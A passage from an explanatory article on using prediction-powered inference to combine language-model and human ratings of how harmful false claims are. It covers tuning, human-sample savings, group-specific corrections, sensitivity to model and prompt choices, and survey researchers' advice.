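A λ of 1 gives the original method, and a λ of 0 ignores the model. For any fixed λ the estimate remains unbiased even if the model is biased, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out, so analysts can choose the value that gives the smallest standard error. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the formula:

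λ = covariance of human and model ratings / [(1 + n / N) × variance of model ratings]

In the example, the covariance is (1.5² + 1.2² − 1.0²) / 2, or 1.345, and λ is 1.345 / (1.1 × 1.44), or about 0.85. The table shows what the 100 human-rated claims are worth once the organization adds the model's ratings:

| | Correlation of model and human ratings | Best λ | Worth without tuning | Worth with tuning |
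|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences with standard deviation 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 197 claims | 203 claims |
| Differences with standard deviation 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 94 claims | 117 claims |

When a model's errors vary as much as human ratings do, tuning preserves some of the gain that would otherwise disappear. Analysts have to estimate λ from the human-rated claims, so the guarantee is only approximate and needs a reasonably large sample.

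### How many human ratings the model saves

Chen, Guo and Li offer a rule of thumb for planning how many claims humans need to rate. When an organization has plenty of model ratings, using them reduces that number by a fraction of about R², the square of the correlation between model and human ratings. The reduction is about 56 percent at a correlation of 0.75 but only 9 percent at 0.3.

Published gains have been closer to the second figure. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Broska and colleagues, who combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. The combined data were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13 percent. Krsteski and colleagues used 100 human responses with two large social surveys and gained up to 14 percent. For a simple mean, a 13 percent gain would require a correlation of about 0.35. In a study by Choi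 and colleagues, simulated respondents' answers about false claims had correlations of 0.24 to 0.32 with people's beliefs, which would give gains of about 6 to 11 percent.

Combining model and human ratings could work better for harm ratings if several women rate each claim, because averaging removes some of the individual differences that a model told only "woman" can't predict. If only one woman rated each of the 100 claims, and women's ratings of the same claim had a standard deviation of 1.3, adding the untuned model's ratings would help as much as having women rate 39 extra claims, instead of 97.

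For the gender gap, the reduction in human ratings depends on a different correlation, the one between the model's gaps and the human gaps across claims. When women and men rate the same claims, Chen, Guo and Li's formula for paired data applies to the gap on each claim. Suppose the human gap varies from claim to claim with a standard deviation of 1.2, and an organization wants an 80 percent chance of detecting an average gap of 0.4 points at the 5 percent level. With human ratings alone, it needs (1.2 × 2.8 / 0.4)², or about 71 claims. Adding a model whose gaps have a correlation of 0.3 with the human gaps reduces this to about 65 claims, and a correlation of 0.75 reduces it to about 31.

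Many of the newer models in the harm experiments would probably do little to reduce the number of human ratings needed to estimate the gap between women and men, because their ratings as a woman and as a man were so similar. If a model gives each claim the same rating in both roles, its ratings can't help identify which claims have wide gaps. They could still help estimate women's mean rating if they were highest for the claims women consider most harmful.

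Small savings may not justify the added complexity. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers with enough human data to estimate a model's errors reliably would be just as happy using that data alone. At a gain of 13 percent, an organization with 100 human-rated claims could get the same precision without the model by having people rate 13 more.

### Whose ratings the correction needs

Each group needs its own human ratings to correct the model's. Suppose the model's mean rating is 4.2 when it answers as a woman and 3.0 when it answers as a man, and the corrections are −0.6 for women and +0.2 for men. The corrected means are 3.6 and 3.2, so the gap shrinks from 1.2 points to 0.4. A single correction based on everyone's ratings would move both means by the same amount and leave the gap at 1.2. Correcting the ratings for Black women or Republican men would also require ratings from those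 groups.

The human sample also has to represent the group. The correction aligns the model's mean with the raters' mean, so a correction based on the 27 workers would reproduce any political skew among them. Reweighting can help if the organization records raters' party and religion. Hullman and colleagues describe a method by Guerdan and colleagues that combines reweighting with a model's predictions and remains valid if either of its two statistical models is correct.

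Having few raters is a problem even if they are typical. Suppose the same ten women rate all 100 claims, and women's average ratings vary with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. This variation contributes a standard error of 0.8 / √10, or about 0.25 points, which the usual formula leaves out. The full standard error is about 0.27 with the model's ratings and 0.29 without them. The improvement is small because the model's ratings reduce only the uncertainty from having few claims.

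The small set of claims that people rate also has to resemble the large set. Last year's claims may be in the model's training data along with their fact-checks, so the model's errors on those claims may not match its errors on new ones. Choosing the claims for human rating at random from new claims would avoid this.

The basic method assumes that the model was not trained on the human ratings used to correct it. Training on those ratings would make the model's errors look too small, which matters for the fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) extends the method to cases where researchers need the same human data for both training and correction. This extension gives more precise results than setting aside part of the data for training.

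### Why a corrected mean leaves the ranking unchanged

Subtracting 0.6 from all 1,000 ratings corrects their mean but leaves the claims in the same order. The model's errors on individual claims remain, with a standard deviation of 1 point in the example. If those errors are independent and normally distributed, then when the model rates two claims one point apart, women will put them in the opposite order about a quarter of the time.

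Correcting every rating by the same amount can make some ratings worse. Suppose 55 percent of the claims are about politics, which the model rates 1.5 points too high, and 45 percent are about abortion, which it rates 0.5 points too low. The average error is 0.55 × 1.5 − 0.45 × 0.5, or 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 from every rating leaves the abortion claims 1.1 points too low.

Hullman and colleagues describe an alternative from Ludwig and colleagues that uses the human-rated claims to predict the model's error from features of each claim, such as its topic. This would lower the ratings of politics claims by 1.5 points and raise those of abortion claims by 0.5, which could change what fact-checkers look at first. But each correction would be based on fewer human-rated claims, and the method would still miss errors that the chosen features don't predict, such as the model failing to distinguish a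 harmful abortion claim from a trivial one.

Human ratings are most useful for ranking when they go to claims near the cut-off for checking. Egami and colleagues' version of calibration allows this if every claim has a known, nonzero chance of selection. An organization could send half of the borderline claims and one in 20 of the others to human raters. When estimating the model's average error, it would count each rated borderline claim twice and each of the other rated claims 20 times. It would then have women's actual ratings for many of the closest decisions and could still calculate a valid average for all claims.

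### How much the choice of model and prompt matters

Without human data, analysts can get very different results from equally reasonable choices. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated 85 people's answers to two psychological scales, one measuring belief that people get what they deserve and the other measuring gut feelings toward African Americans compared with European Americans. He produced 252 configurations by varying the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the demographic details and the way the prompt presented the questions.

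In the human data, the two scales had a correlation of 0.26. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. One GPT-3.5 configuration gave 0.24, close to the human figure, but raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 changed the result to −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 gave 0.00. The human figure is uncertain too, since random halves of the human sample typically differed by almost as much as the simulations differed from people. But this doesn't explain why the simulations disagreed so much with one another, because they all simulated the same 85 people.

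Cummins also reran part of the study in which Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3 to simulate ANES respondents. He tried 66 configurations and compared how strongly people's characteristics and answers were associated in the human and simulated data. Among the 53 configurations that gave usable results, the correlation between the human and simulated associations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. It was 0.72 in the original study's data. Depending on the configuration, a researcher who tried only one could have concluded that the method works well or that it hardly works.

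Choosing the configuration that best matches a small human sample is risky too. Cummins split the 85 people into two halves and chose the configuration that came closest to the correlation in the first half. Its result differed from the human correlation by 0.003 in that half and by 0.381 in the second. In his other test, with 500 ANES respondents, the chosen configuration did almost as well in the second half (0.80) as in the first (0.88). He recommends choosing a configuration on one part of the human data and testing it on another, reporting results for all plausible configurations, and registering the plan in advance.

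Calibrating model ratings against a human sample makes the choice of model matter less. The nine models in the harm experiments had very different gender gaps on abortion claims. If an organization corrected each model with the same human ratings, all nine results would estimate the same human gap, and a poor choice of model would mainly make the estimate less precise. This protection weakens if analysts try many prompts and keep the one whose corrected result they like best, so they should choose the prompt beforehand or by using separate human ratings.

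### What survey methodologists advise

Survey methodologists are wary of replacing respondents with models. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) call synthetic responses the riskiest of the core uses of AI they examined in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research. They see particular risk in samples with no human respondents, and less risk in using synthetic responses to find faults in a questionnaire before people answer it. They also suspect that simulations are least accurate for the groups that are most expensive to reach, where a substitute would save the most money.

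Some members of the task force work for Gallup, Pew or NORC (a research organization at the University of Chicago), all of which conduct surveys. NORC's *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents* takes a position similar to the task force's. But the task force also included researchers from Microsoft and Meta, and much of its advice would apply to any measuring instrument.

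Rothschild and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance how accurate a model has to be, and to test it on the actual task with people from the target population. They also recommend checking whether small changes to the prompt or a different model would change the conclusions, and advise against relying on another model as the main judge of the results. Publications should disclose what the researchers used AI for, how they validated it and how many people took part. In the worked example, the researchers would report how many women rated the 100 claims, since readers told only of "1,100 rated claims" could not tell if just ten women had taken part.

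Rothschild and colleagues also recommend rerunning the model on a fixed set of data from time to time, because developers can change models without notice. The human-rated claims could serve this purpose. After an update like the one that reversed GPT-3.5's error on immigration claims, an organization using prediction-powered inference could run the new version on both sets of claims and calculate a new correction from the existing human ratings. It would need new ratings only when public opinion or the kinds of claims in circulation had changed.
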